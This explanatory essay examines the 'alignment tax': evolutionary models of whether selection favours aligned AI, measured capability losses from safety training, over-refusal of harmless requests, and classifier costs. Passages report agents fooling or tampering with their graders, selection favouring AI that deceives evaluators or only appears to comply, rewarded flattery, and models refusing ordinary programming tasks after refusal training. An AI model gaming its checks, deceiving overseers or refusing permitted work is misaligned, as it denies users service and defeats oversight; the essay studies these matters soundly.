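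His discussion of testing shows how such dials can exist even if the alignment tax is negative overall. Some testing improves a product because it reveals faults the developer would want to fix anyway. Beyond a certain point, more testing takes time and staff that could have gone into the next system. Suppose the first month of testing makes an agent 10% more valuable to customers, and the second makes it 3% less valuable because it comes out late. An agent with two months of testing is almost 7% better than an untested one, but 3% worse than a rival with one month. A developer that cares only about sales will stop after the first month.

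AE Studio accepts in its post that such choices remain, but argues that a good technique can shift the whole tradeoff, giving developers systems that are both safer and more capable than before. This would be valuable, but it doesn't determine which setting of the dial prevails. Byrnes thought a safety proposal could succeed despite the dials, and he wanted to know how large the tax was because people are more likely to comply with a small one. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes developers who will give up only a limited amount of usefulness and do so where it adds the most safety. Techniques that sacrifice less usefulness would make these developers' systems safer even if the tax stayed positive, though Redwood cautions that developers don't necessarily choose this way.

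Critics of AE Studio's post also pointed out that unconstrained agents can use the same techniques. One commenter imagined telling the people who rate a model's answers to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness. The commenter doubted this would reduce the model's capabilities and thought it might increase them, since users already complain about refusals. Selection depends on relative fitness, so a technique that raises the fitness of both kinds of agent by 20% leaves the selection coefficient, s, unchanged.

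AE Studio replied that with some techniques, the gain in capability is integral to making the model safer, and gave RLHF as the best example. The early GPT-4 that Labenz tested counts against this, because OpenAI had evidently made it helpful without making it harmless.

Another critic argued that an agent must do worse at its own goal if it also has to serve someone else's. Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, replied that developers could make other people's interests part of the agent's own goals, and that many social skills might depend on this. But buyers judge an agent by how well it serves the buyers' goals, and an agent that sincerely cares about strangers still loses its owner a sale when it declines to mislead a customer.

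Safety constraints give an agent a competitive advantage only if s is negative against the best unconstrained rival, one with all the same training for usefulness but none of the constraints. Comparing a finished assistant with the raw model it came from cannot establish this, because few customers would choose the raw model. Constrained and unconstrained agents could both be ten times as useful as the raw model, and the constrained ones could still lose share to the unconstrained ones.

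## The view that the outcome depends on whom people reward

Boudry and Friederich argued that natural selection need not make AI selfish as long as people decide which systems reproduce. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to examine how well people have to choose. In the model, helping people always puts an AI agent at some disadvantage, and helpful agents can gain share only if people can tell which agents are helpful and treat them better than the rest.

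### A hedge against shared failures

The individual in the model is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of an AI model. Instances that inherit the same policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year.

In each generation, an instance takes one of two actions. A self-directed instance spends everything it earns on making more copies. An aligned instance gives up a fraction c of its earnings, the alignment tax, to provide a service to people, such as public-health work. Each lineage inherits a probability f that an instance takes the aligned action. Because a lineage has many instances, f is also the share of them that are aligned.

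Most generations are normal, but with probability p, a shock such as a flaw in shared software or a power failure disables every instance at once. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report of running about 10,000 agents simultaneously on one mathematical problem as an example of how many copies can depend on the same system. After a shock, people restore aligned instances with probability a and self-directed ones with probability 1 − a. The targeting accuracy, a, ranges from 1/2 for people who choose blindly to 1 for people who never make a mistake. People may also reward instances in normal generations, with the same accuracy.

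The average number of copies that an instance leaves in the next generation is then as follows.

| | Shock (probability p) | Normal generation (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | aH + h | m(1 − c + aB) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − a)H + h | m(1 + (1 − a)B) |

Here H is the number of copies an instance gains if people restore it, h is the number it gains from the lineage's own ability to repair itself, m is the normal yield, and B is the reward as a fraction of that yield.

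With a = 0.9, a 10% tax, no rewards and no self-repair, the selection coefficient, s, is 0.1 in a normal generation. In a shock, s is −8, because aligned instances leave nine times as many copies as self-directed ones. Whether normal generations or shocks matter more depends on how growth accumulates over time.

Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, explain this with imaginary animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Three generations in four are sunny, and then a valley nest yields three offspring and a plateau nest yields none. In rainy generations, a plateau nest yields three and a valley nest yields none. Animals that always choose the valley have the most offspring on average. In a simulation, ten of them grew to almost 16 million in 13 generations, but then it rained and they all died. Animals that chose the valley 75%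 of the time numbered only about 31,000 at that point, but 174 million after 25 generations.

A population's size is the product of its growth factors, so a single generation with a growth factor of zero makes it extinct. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the type with the highest average log growth eventually outnumbers the others. A lineage can therefore do better by keeping some aligned instances, even though each earns less in most generations, much as a household pays for fire insurance.

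### What selection favours

Write r = 2a − 1 for the difference between an aligned and a self-directed instance's chances of getting help. It is 0 when people choose blindly and 1 when they choose perfectly. A lineage's average log growth is

p log[(1 − a)H + h + f r H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 + (1 − a)B + f(rB − c))].

The first term is growth in shocks and the second is growth in normal generations. Lo and Zhao prove that one value of f maximises this sum, and that there are three cases.

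If people choose among AI instances without regard to alignment, r is zero and selection favours no alignment. Aligned instances bear the tax and get nothing extra for it. They may make people richer and better able to maintain computers, but every lineage benefits from that, including those that contributed nothing. AI's dependence on people is therefore not enough to make selection favour alignment.

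If rB is at least c, selection favours full alignment, because the expected extra reward covers the tax in normal generations and aligned instances also do better in shocks. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, by which an animal's costly help to a relative spreads if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Here, targeting accuracy replaces relatedness. In both cases the benefit must reach others who carry the same trait, which happens through shared genes in Hamilton's rule and through people's choices here.

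If targeting is better than blind but rB is less than c, setting the derivative of the growth rate to zero gives

f = p[1 + (1 − a)B]/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − a)/r − (1 − p)(h/H)/r,

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The first term is the value of alignment as a hedge, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the net cost of alignment. The second is leakage, the help that goes to self-directed instances by mistake. The third is substitution, because a lineage that can repair itself has less need to earn human help.

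Suppose shocks come in 2% of generations, alignment reduces yield by 10%, and people give no rewards. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, the last two terms are zero and f is p/c, or 20%. Under less favourable conditions, f falls quickly.

| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair, as a share of human capacity | Reward, as a share of normal yield | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
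| 90% | 0 | 0 | 7.8% |
| 90% | 5% | 0 | 1.6% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 90% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |

Without rewards, alignment disappears if people's accuracy is below about 85.5%, even if the AI cannot repair itself. It also disappears if the AI can repair itself at about 20% of human capacity, even if people never make a mistake.

Rewards have a much larger effect. With a reward of 12.5% and 90% accuracy, an aligned instance gains 11.25% of normal yield on average and a self-directed one gains 1.25%. The 10% difference exactly offsets the tax. In this example, selection favours full alignment at a reward of only about 10.4%, because better treatment after shocks makes up the rest. If a company wants constrained agents to survive, a modest but reliable reward helps far more than a promise to rescue them after a disaster.

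### How the incentive wears away

Technology can remove the need for human help. In the example with 90% accuracy, an aligned instance gives up 10% of its yield for an expected gain of 80% of H in a shock, a return of 8H per unit of yield. Suppose a lineage could spend the same resources on its own backups. Once backups return more than 8H per unit, selection favours lineages that put everything into backups and nothing into alignment. The change is sudden because backups and alignment provide the same protection, so selection favours whichever provides more of it per unit of yield.

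Growth alone can have a similar effect. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, a larger AI population means less help for each. At 90% accuracy, alignment disappears once self-repair reaches 6.3% of human capacity per instance. A population at 5% would pass that threshold after growing by 27%, even if its ability to repair itself did not improve. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without people. Otherwise, shocks can shrink the population and alignment may return. The argument is weaker for software faults because one patch can repair any number of copies.

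People may also stop choosing carefully. Careful choice is a public good, because checking how an agent behaves takes effort, while anyone may benefit from the alignment that results. In Lo and Zhao's model, people either target their help or help blindly, and the more successful type spreads. If both types benefit equally from aligned AI, the effort of checking leaves those who target worse off, so they gradually disappear, and alignment disappears with them.

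The outcome can be better if people who target keep some of the benefit, but then there is a tipping point. In the example without self-repair or rewards, even people who target without error would have to make up more than 71% of the population before selection favoured any alignment. If they were right 90% of the time, they would have to make up more than 89%. Below these levels, people get nothing in return for targeting. In the model, these habits pass slowly from one human generation to the next, but customers who copied one another's purchasing habits could reach the same result much sooner. The model also assumes that only people reward and punish, though other agents might do some of this too.

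A high share of aligned instances may not last after the incentives end, but it can take a long time to fall. In one set of simulations, penalties and rewards made most instances aligned and then stopped. The aligned share averaged at least 87% over the next 50 AI generations, although selection was moving it towards values between 20% and 48%. The median time to approach those values was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, which is at least 150 years. Agents that learn or redesign themselves could adjust faster. Under a stated condition, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) ranks evolution directed by the agents themselves as the fastest, followed by evolution that passes on what agents have learned, and then natural selection alone.

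### Some alignment may be too little

Selection maximises the growth of AI lineages, so the alignment it favours may be less than people need. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the two effects are equally strong per instance and have no upper limit, people need more than half of all AI activity to be aligned, far above the 20% in the best case without rewards.

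The outcome then depends on how well AI can repair itself. If AI can outgrow the human population without human help, too little alignment eventually drives the human population to zero. If AI cannot repair itself at all, a shrinking human population restores fewer AI instances after each shock. AI then does less harm, and the human population does not fall to zero.

To see how demanding the requirement is, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they chose for illustration. With no rewards and no self-repair, only 2.4% of the combinations produced enough alignment. A reward of 20% of normal yield raised this to 36.4%. These percentages are not estimates of humanity's chances, because nobody has good data on the parameters. In particular, there is no record of how often failures occur that would destroy every instance people did not restore. The harm from self-directed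 AI is also an assumption, since a self-directed agent that sells something useful might do people no harm.

### When people reward both work and good conduct

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and following a rule. An assistant might have to decide whether to send someone a document they have no permission to see. In the paper's main example, people reward finishing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Every copy faces the same judgment, and copies that make the wrong choice leave no successors.

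If people reward finishing the task 80% of the time and following the rule 20% of the time, the lineage that grows fastest has 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% follow the rule. A copy in this lineage makes the right choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while one that always finishes the task is right 80% of the time. But a lineage of only such copies disappears the first time people reward following the rule, which happens after five generations on average. Selection therefore keeps rule-following about as common as the rewards for it. Where people never reward breaking the rule, the best policy is never to break it.

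By contrast, selection in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks removes every copy that stops to follow a rule. A developer who picks the best performer there may be picking the agent that will do worst once conduct matters.

Later training of this kind can also undo good conduct. In the model, an agent that has learned from 100 experiences in which people rewarded it for following the rule needs 100 contrary ones before it breaks the rule at least half the time, but it is more likely than not to break the rule at least once within the first 12. An agent that gives more weight to recent experience can reverse its behavior within seven contrary experiences, however long it followed the rule before. Similarly, small neural networks that kept training on their full history resisted the change, while two that trained only on the newest example broke the rule more than 97% of the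 time after three or four contrary experiences per situation.

### Which results survive weaker assumptions

Both models assume that copies of an agent choose independently, so a lineage can contain a mixture of choices. Real copies share the same internal parameters and may all respond alike. Lo and Zhao also examined the opposite extreme, in which every instance of a lineage takes the same action in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. With the earlier values for shocks and cost, and no rewards or self-repair, full alignment would require accuracy of about 99.4%. Under the same conditions, some alignment would require 85.5% if copies acted independently. Even with perfect accuracy, self-repair at 0.6% of human capacity would be enough to eliminate full alignment.

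Hedging also matters only if copies face the same risks. Brennan and colleagues let the rewarded action be the same for every copy in some generations and differ from copy to copy in the rest. If the rewarded action is the same in half of the generations, the best share of copies finishing the task rises from 80% to 88%. If it is the same in a tenth of them, the best share is 97%, and if it is never the same, every copy should finish the task. Many commercial agents are close to that last case, because each customer judges only the agent they use. A new safety standard or a platform's ban is closer to a risk that all copies share.

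The same change would have a severe effect in the model of restoration and rewards. If each instance failed independently, selection would favour the action that left more copies on average. In the example with 90% accuracy and no rewards, selection would favour alignment only if a restored instance left more than six times as many copies as an instance does in a normal generation.

Milder punishment also weakens the incentive to follow the rule. If copies that wrongly finish the task keep 20% of their successors, the lineage in the 80:20 example grows fastest by never following it.

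The condition rB ≥ c is much more robust. If the expected extra reward covers the tax, aligned agents do at least as well in normal generations and better in shocks, so selection favours alignment whether or not copies act together or fail together. Rewards in ordinary trade therefore support constrained agents more reliably than help after rare disasters. These rewards still depend on whether people can recognise the behaviour they want.

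People may reward agents that convincingly imitate safe ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system gets. In this model, if deceiving human evaluators gets a system more computing power than its usefulness alone would, selection favours both usefulness and deception. Lo and Zhao likewise find that when evaluations are imperfect, overly strong penalties can favour agents that only appear to comply.

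Harris suggests replacing human judgment with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. That would remove one opportunity for deception, but it could also create the environment Brennan and colleagues warn about, which rewards only finished tasks. Agents can also game automatic grading. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

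People can also see an agent's behaviour clearly and still reward the wrong thing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI is selected for satisfying its users, which makes it submissive and flattering instead of domineering, and that it may then reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs. The experiments on flattery described earlier fit this account. The model of restoration and rewards excludes such misdirected rewards by assuming that targeting is never worse than blind choice. If people reward flattery more often than honesty, a falls below 1/2 and r becomes negative. Larger rewards would then speed up the loss of honest agents.

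## What safety training costs in capability

Whether rewards can offset the alignment tax depends on its size, and Lo and Zhao's 10% was only an illustration. The easiest part of the tax to measure is the change in a model's test scores after safety training. Published estimates range from a small gain to a loss of two thirds of the score, and much of the variation comes from how researchers did the training.

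### Forgetting, and the loss of reasoning

Askell and colleagues found in 2021 that prompting large models with sample dialogues barely reduced their capability, but prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so this is little evidence about the effects of training. When OpenAI trained models on human feedback in 2022, the results included small losses on standard language tasks, as Young (2026) recounts in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, while Anthropic's large models improved with this kind of training.

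*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin et al., 2023) tracked capability losses during training. A 3-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions wrote several answers to each request, a second model scored them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the first model learned from the best one. As the scores rose, the first model's translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

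The researchers treated this as forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities it doesn't exercise. Of the remedies they tried, the most effective was to average the parameters from before and after the training:

new parameters = (1 − α) × before + α × after.

A smaller α preserves more of the old abilities but less of the alignment. Every remedy reduced the alignment tax, but also reduced the gain in scores.

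Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, can lose much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, drawn from one of two datasets. SafeChain's examples include long reasoning before the response, while DirectRefusal's use the same short thought that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. The reasoning score below is the average of three tests in mathematics and science, and the last column is the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

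| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, the original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model more capable but much less safe. Ten minutes of training on DirectRefusal, using eight processors, restored its safety but lowered its reasoning score by more than reasoning training had raised it. Training on SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

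Some of the lost capability is unwillingness rather than lost skill. A model trained repeatedly on the same refusal may learn to refuse everything. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) observed in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that models trained on DirectRefusal in the usual way often refused ordinary programming tasks. The customer gets no program in either case, but a developer can probably fix needless refusals more easily than restore lost skill.

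Huang and colleagues thought the tradeoff between safety and capability seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the known remedies still left a slight loss of capability, though later results are better.

### Training that disturbs less

Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept the order of training and the DirectRefusal data but restricted how the model could change. Ordinary training can alter every number in a model's large tables of parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each table and adds a correction, which is the product of two much thinner tables. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the correction is one column multiplied by one row. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million.

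If refusing harmful requests is a simple change, a model should need only a simple correction to learn it. On three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, a rank-1 correction was enough to match the safety of ordinary training while keeping reasoning close to its original level. The smallest model improved slightly, and the largest lost a little in mathematics and programming. The method did not work well on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory predicts such failures. Under this theory, an unnecessarily large correction does less damage to an ability that is spread across many dimensions, as reasoning probably is.

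Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, changed the training data instead. Safety examples usually come from another model or a person, so a model trained on them also learns an unfamiliar way of writing. They had the model rewrite each example in its own words, then trained it on the results. Where a rewrite was rambling or commented on the task, they kept the original wording. With the DirectRefusal dataset, this reduced the capability loss from 39 points to 9. With two other safety datasets, the model still lost 14 and 16 points.

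They got the best result by combining the rewritten examples with a form of low-rank training, which made the model safe without reducing its reasoning score. Low-rank training on the original examples also left reasoning intact, but only because it hardly changed the model, which gave safe answers 38.3% of the time both before and after. Xue and Mirzasoleiman had succeeded with the same data on other models, perhaps because their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was five times as high. A low alignment tax is therefore informative only when the training has been shown to make the model safer.

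*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model with rewards instead of examples to copy. A second model grades each response to a harmful request on four points: whether the reasoning covers safety, whether anything in it is harmful, whether the answer is consistent with the reasoning, and whether the refusal includes useful advice. The same training also includes mathematics, programming and general questions, and teaches the model to answer harmless requests that look dangerous.

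*Alignment Pretraining* starts much earlier. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. The models were then tested on thousands of scenarios with a safe and an unsafe option. Before any further training, they chose the unsafe option 45% of the time without the synthetic text and 9% with it. On questions that the synthetic text did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The synthetic text reduced capability by 4 points. Adding it only in the last tenth or hundredth of training reduced capability by 2 points and kept much of the benefit.

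| Method | Model size (parameters) | Safety, before and after | Capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, original wording | 7 billion | 38.3% → 99.5% safe answers | 57.8 → 18.5 |
| DirectRefusal, model's own wording | 7 billion | 38.3% → 96.3% safe answers | 57.8 → 48.7 |
| Own wording and low-rank training | 7 billion | 38.3% → 98.7% safe answers | 57.8 → 59.2 |
| Graded rewards | 7 billion | 44.0 → 92.8 average safety score | 65.5 → 64.8 |
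| Synthetic text throughout pretraining | 6.9 billion | 34% → 9% unsafe choices | 49 → 45 |

The first three rows come from Xie and colleagues and use the same tests, but the other two studies measured both safety and capability differently. In the last row, "before" means a model trained without the synthetic text, and both models received the same later training.

A small average loss can include a larger loss in one skill. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost less than a point overall, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the models given synthetic text throughout training lost 11 points on a test of everyday physical reasoning and none on following instructions. Each run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the researchers could not repeat runs to measure how much scores vary by chance.

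### Can the tax reach zero?

Young offers a mathematical answer. A language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in another makes it more capable. Safety training may move the point by a distance of at most B, because developers usually penalise large departures from the original model. If α is the angle between the two directions, the greatest safety gain ΔS available for a given change in capability ΔC is

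ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

If capability must not change, ΔC is zero and the greatest safety gain is B sin α. The developer can therefore gain some safety without changing capability unless the two directions coincide or are exactly opposite. At 90 degrees, the developer can gain the full B this way. If B = 1 and the angle is 120 degrees, the directions partly oppose each other. The developer can then gain 0.87 units of safety with no change in capability, but gaining the full unit lowers capability by half a unit. At 60 degrees, 0.87 units are again available with no change in capability, but gaining the full unit raises capability by half a unit, so the alignment tax is negative.

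Young summarises the overlap between safety and capability as a tax rate, τ = cos² α, where α is the angle between them. Because τ is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, it measures how closely the two are linked but not whether they help or hinder each other. The hardest case is 180 degrees, where capability falls as safety rises. Young instead calls an angle near zero the hardest case, but by the formula safety and capability then rise together.

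A real model has many abilities worth preserving, so the free safety is B√(1 − τ), where τ measures how much of the safety direction lies in the span of all the capability directions. Preserving another ability can raise τ but never lower it, so a developer who wants to preserve everything may have little free safety left.

Larger models should have more room. If the overlaps between safety and unrelated abilities are random, Young's estimate is

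τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d,

where m′ is the number of unrelated abilities and d the number of dimensions. A hundred such abilities add about 0.024 to the tax rate in a model with 4,096 dimensions, and half as much in a model with twice as many. The remaining part, τ₀, comes from the tasks themselves and does not shrink. Young suggests persuasive writing, which may draw on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does, and advanced chemistry, which includes knowledge of dangerous compounds.

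So the tax could reach zero for some abilities but not for others. However, Young did no experiments, and the equations hold only for small changes to a model. Young also assumes that the safety direction is known, although a developer might choose the wrong one.

Sun and colleagues apply similar geometry during training. At each step they calculate one direction of change that improves safety and another that improves reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part from the safety direction:

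corrected safety direction = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r,

where g_s and g_r are the safety and reasoning directions. The corrected direction is at right angles to g_r, so a very small step along it leaves reasoning unchanged. Real steps are not that small, and their errors can accumulate. In the experiments the correction made a modest difference. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on a mathematics test, and the fall in its programming score happened despite the correction.

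### Compared with what?

The size of the tax also depends on which model researchers use as the baseline. Huang and colleagues tested three reasoning models derived from the same chat model, so their figures allow several comparisons. The table shows scores on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, after training on SafeChain.

| Model | Score after safety training | Against the original chat model | Against itself before safety training | Against the best model without safety training |
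|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 51.5 | +11.1 | −7.1 | −7.1 |
| DeepSeek32B | 54.6 | +14.2 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| LIMO32B | 41.4 | +1.0 | −8.1 | −17.2 |

All three models seem to have a negative tax when compared with the original chat model, but the gain comes from their reasoning training. LIMO32B scored 8 points lower after safety training than before it. A customer who cared only about science questions could choose s1.1-32B without safety training, which scores 17 points higher than the safety-trained LIMO32B. About 9 of those points aren't part of the tax because that gap existed before any safety training, but the customer would still see the full difference.

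A model's earlier version can stand in for the best unconstrained rival only if safety training was the only later change. In *SAVeR²*, the model also practised mathematics and programming. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.7 points lower than its earlier version, but if that practice alone would have raised its score by 3 points, the tax was 3.7 points. Sun and colleagues use a reasoning-only comparison in their mathematical analysis, but their main results compare the finished model with the original.

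The test procedure can even make a capability loss look like a gain. The SafeChain paper reported that SafeChain improved reasoning on some tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the programming tests caused this, because the testing software supplied the opening words of each answer. Those words pushed models that would have refused into writing code, and prevented reasoning models from thinking first.

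Chance can also produce small differences in scores. DeepSeek32B's 1-point loss was two questions out of 198, and the standard error of a single score on a test that size is about 3.5 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Frontier models and the likely range

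Most of these results come from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The largest model studied, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion. Sun and colleagues gave it 500 steps of safety training on 1,024 processors. Afterward, its reasoning was safe on 73% of harmful requests, up from 38%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. But DeepSeek had already given the model safety training before releasing it in January 2025, so the drop in its MMLU score reflects the effect of adding more.

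Sun and colleagues also list scores for commercial models from Anthropic and Google, but without scores for the same models before safety training, these cannot show how much the training reduced the models' capabilities. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single, broad safety test that developers apply consistently across frontier models. They also cite an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks, which found high or very high saturation in 29. The best models' scores on those 29 are too close together to separate the models reliably, so a small alignment tax could easily go undetected.

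For small open models, ordinary safety training has lowered test scores by between 1 and 39 points. With the best recent methods, results range from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 1.5. The gains are small enough to be chance or the result of extra practice, so the evidence fits a tax near zero better than a clearly negative one, where safety training improves capability. The evidence is weaker for frontier models doing long tasks with tools, because these tests mostly use short questions with known answers.

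A better experiment would start with two copies of a frontier model that has not yet had safety training. Researchers would train both with the same amount of compute, using all of it to make one copy more useful but setting part of it aside for safety training in the other. They would repeat the training several times, then give both versions the same safety tests and paid work, such as repairing software or preparing accounts. They would need about 8,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in success rate, if the two versions had different results on a tenth of the tasks.

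## What refusals, monitoring and delayed release cost

Safety measures can burden users and developers without lowering a model's test scores. The model may refuse harmless requests or give less thorough answers than it could. Its developer may pay for a second system to check its output, people may have to approve its actions, and its release may be delayed. Mathematics and programming tests barely reflect these burdens because their questions rarely look dangerous.

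### Harmless requests that look dangerous

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tried to measure refusals and thin answers with one number. They paired each of four open models with an unaligned version that had lost most of its tendency to refuse. Both versions answered 300 harmless requests that look sensitive, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). A language model, GPT-5-mini, judged which answer was more useful, with instructions to give no credit for refusing. The "Safety Cost" is the unaligned version's win rate. They also translated the requests into other languages. The table averages their results over three collections of 100 requests each.

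| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 44.1% | 51.9% | 54.7% | 53.9% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 34.0% | 40.0% | 41.4% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 33.6% | 37.6% | 36.9% | 37.6% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, without step-by-step reasoning | 57.4% | 55.6% | 47.0% | 44.1% | 43.8% | 45.0% |

A tie counts as half a win for each side, so two identical models would score 50%, and only a figure above 50% means users lost something overall. Gemma's 17.5% in English means the judge strongly preferred the safety-trained version. Only six of the 24 figures are above 50%.

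Ties also pull the win rate towards 50%, because each counts as half a win. If the unaligned version wins 5 comparisons out of 100, loses 15 and ties 80, its win rate is 45%, the same as if it had won 45 and lost 55. Ties were common. Native speakers judged some of the same pairs as GPT-5-mini, and at least one of them called a tie in 41 of 98 English pairs and 24 of 98 Korean pairs. In the remaining pairs, the speaker and GPT-5-mini agreed on the better answer about nine times in ten.

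A model can get worse at answering harmless questions when it loses its safety constraints. One reason is that the unaligned versions had also lost some general ability. On ordinary multilingual tests, Gemma's unaligned version scored almost 4 points below the original, and Llama's scored less than half a point below. Answer length probably matters too. In English, Gemma's unaligned answers were typically 29% shorter than the originals and Qwen3's were 26% longer, and across the four models the win rate rises with relative length. The absolute figures are therefore a poor estimate of the alignment tax.

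The differences between languages are more reliable. On average, the alignment tax was higher in the other five languages than in English, by 19.3 points for Gemma and 10.9 for Qwen2.5. Comparing only answers of similar length reduced these gaps to 13.3 and 8.0 points. Llama had almost no average gap. Qwen3's tax was higher in English, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to safety training having less effect in other languages. Some users get both less protection and a higher tax. Safety training cut Llama's rate of harmful answers by 22.5 points in English but only 16.8 in Korean, and the tax was still higher in Korean.

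### Thin answers

Refusals account for most of the alignment tax only in the hardest collection, whose requests come closest to being harmful. There, Gemma refused 22 of 100 requests in English and 53 in Vietnamese, while its unaligned version refused none. In another collection, Qwen2.5 refused 9 of 100 requests in both English and Korean, but its unaligned version's win rate was 34.5% in English and 52% in Korean. That gap between the languages must come mostly from the answers themselves.

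One request was for ways to test security cameras. The safety-trained model listed ten checks and the unaligned one listed fourteen, including a test of any connected alarm, and the judge slightly preferred the longer list. Yoon and colleagues used another model to sort the judge's reasons in cases where both versions had answered. The most common reasons were practical detail and breadth, followed by accuracy and clarity. They conclude that safety training makes answers less thorough as well as causing refusals. But the sorting included wins by either version, so it shows that detail often decided the comparison and is much weaker evidence of which version supplied it.

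They also ran a small, cleaner experiment, training two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 80,000 examples each. Both copies shared 60,000 examples. The other 20,000 were English safety examples for one copy and ordinary multilingual instructions for the other. The safety-trained copy did worse in English, where the other copy won 57.9% of the time, but better in the four other languages tested, where the other copy won between 39.5% and 43.8% of the time.

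These requests were all unusual. On 300 everyday instructions, speakers of other languages were no longer at a disadvantage with Qwen2.5, and their disadvantage with Gemma fell to about 6 points. How much a customer loses therefore depends on how often their work comes near the boundary between harmless and harmful.

### What checking costs in everyday use

Most customers rarely have a harmless request refused. Anthropic has published figures for its classifiers, separate systems that read a conversation and block dangerous material. The first version, from 2025, increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic had described the increase in refusals as statistically insignificant when it introduced the system, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper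 on the successor, says both increases limited how widely the first version could be used.

The successor adds about 1% to computing costs, because it runs a very light check on every exchange and a more demanding one only when the first flags something suspicious. This design cut the computing part of the tax by more than nine tenths in about a year. In a month of real traffic, the successor refused 0.05% of harmless requests, down from 0.38%.

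These classifiers look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Monitoring for other kinds of harm would add to the cost, as would refusals by the model itself. The 1% is a share of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, a large model, and the same check might be a bigger share for a small one. Still, 0.05% is far below the refusal rates of 10% to 22% in English on the hardest collection, so such a benchmark is unsuitable for estimating how often ordinary customers will meet refusals.

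Refusal rates are also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "safe completions", in which a model gives as much help as it safely can instead of refusing. A refusal rate doesn't count the help users lose when they get only a partial answer.

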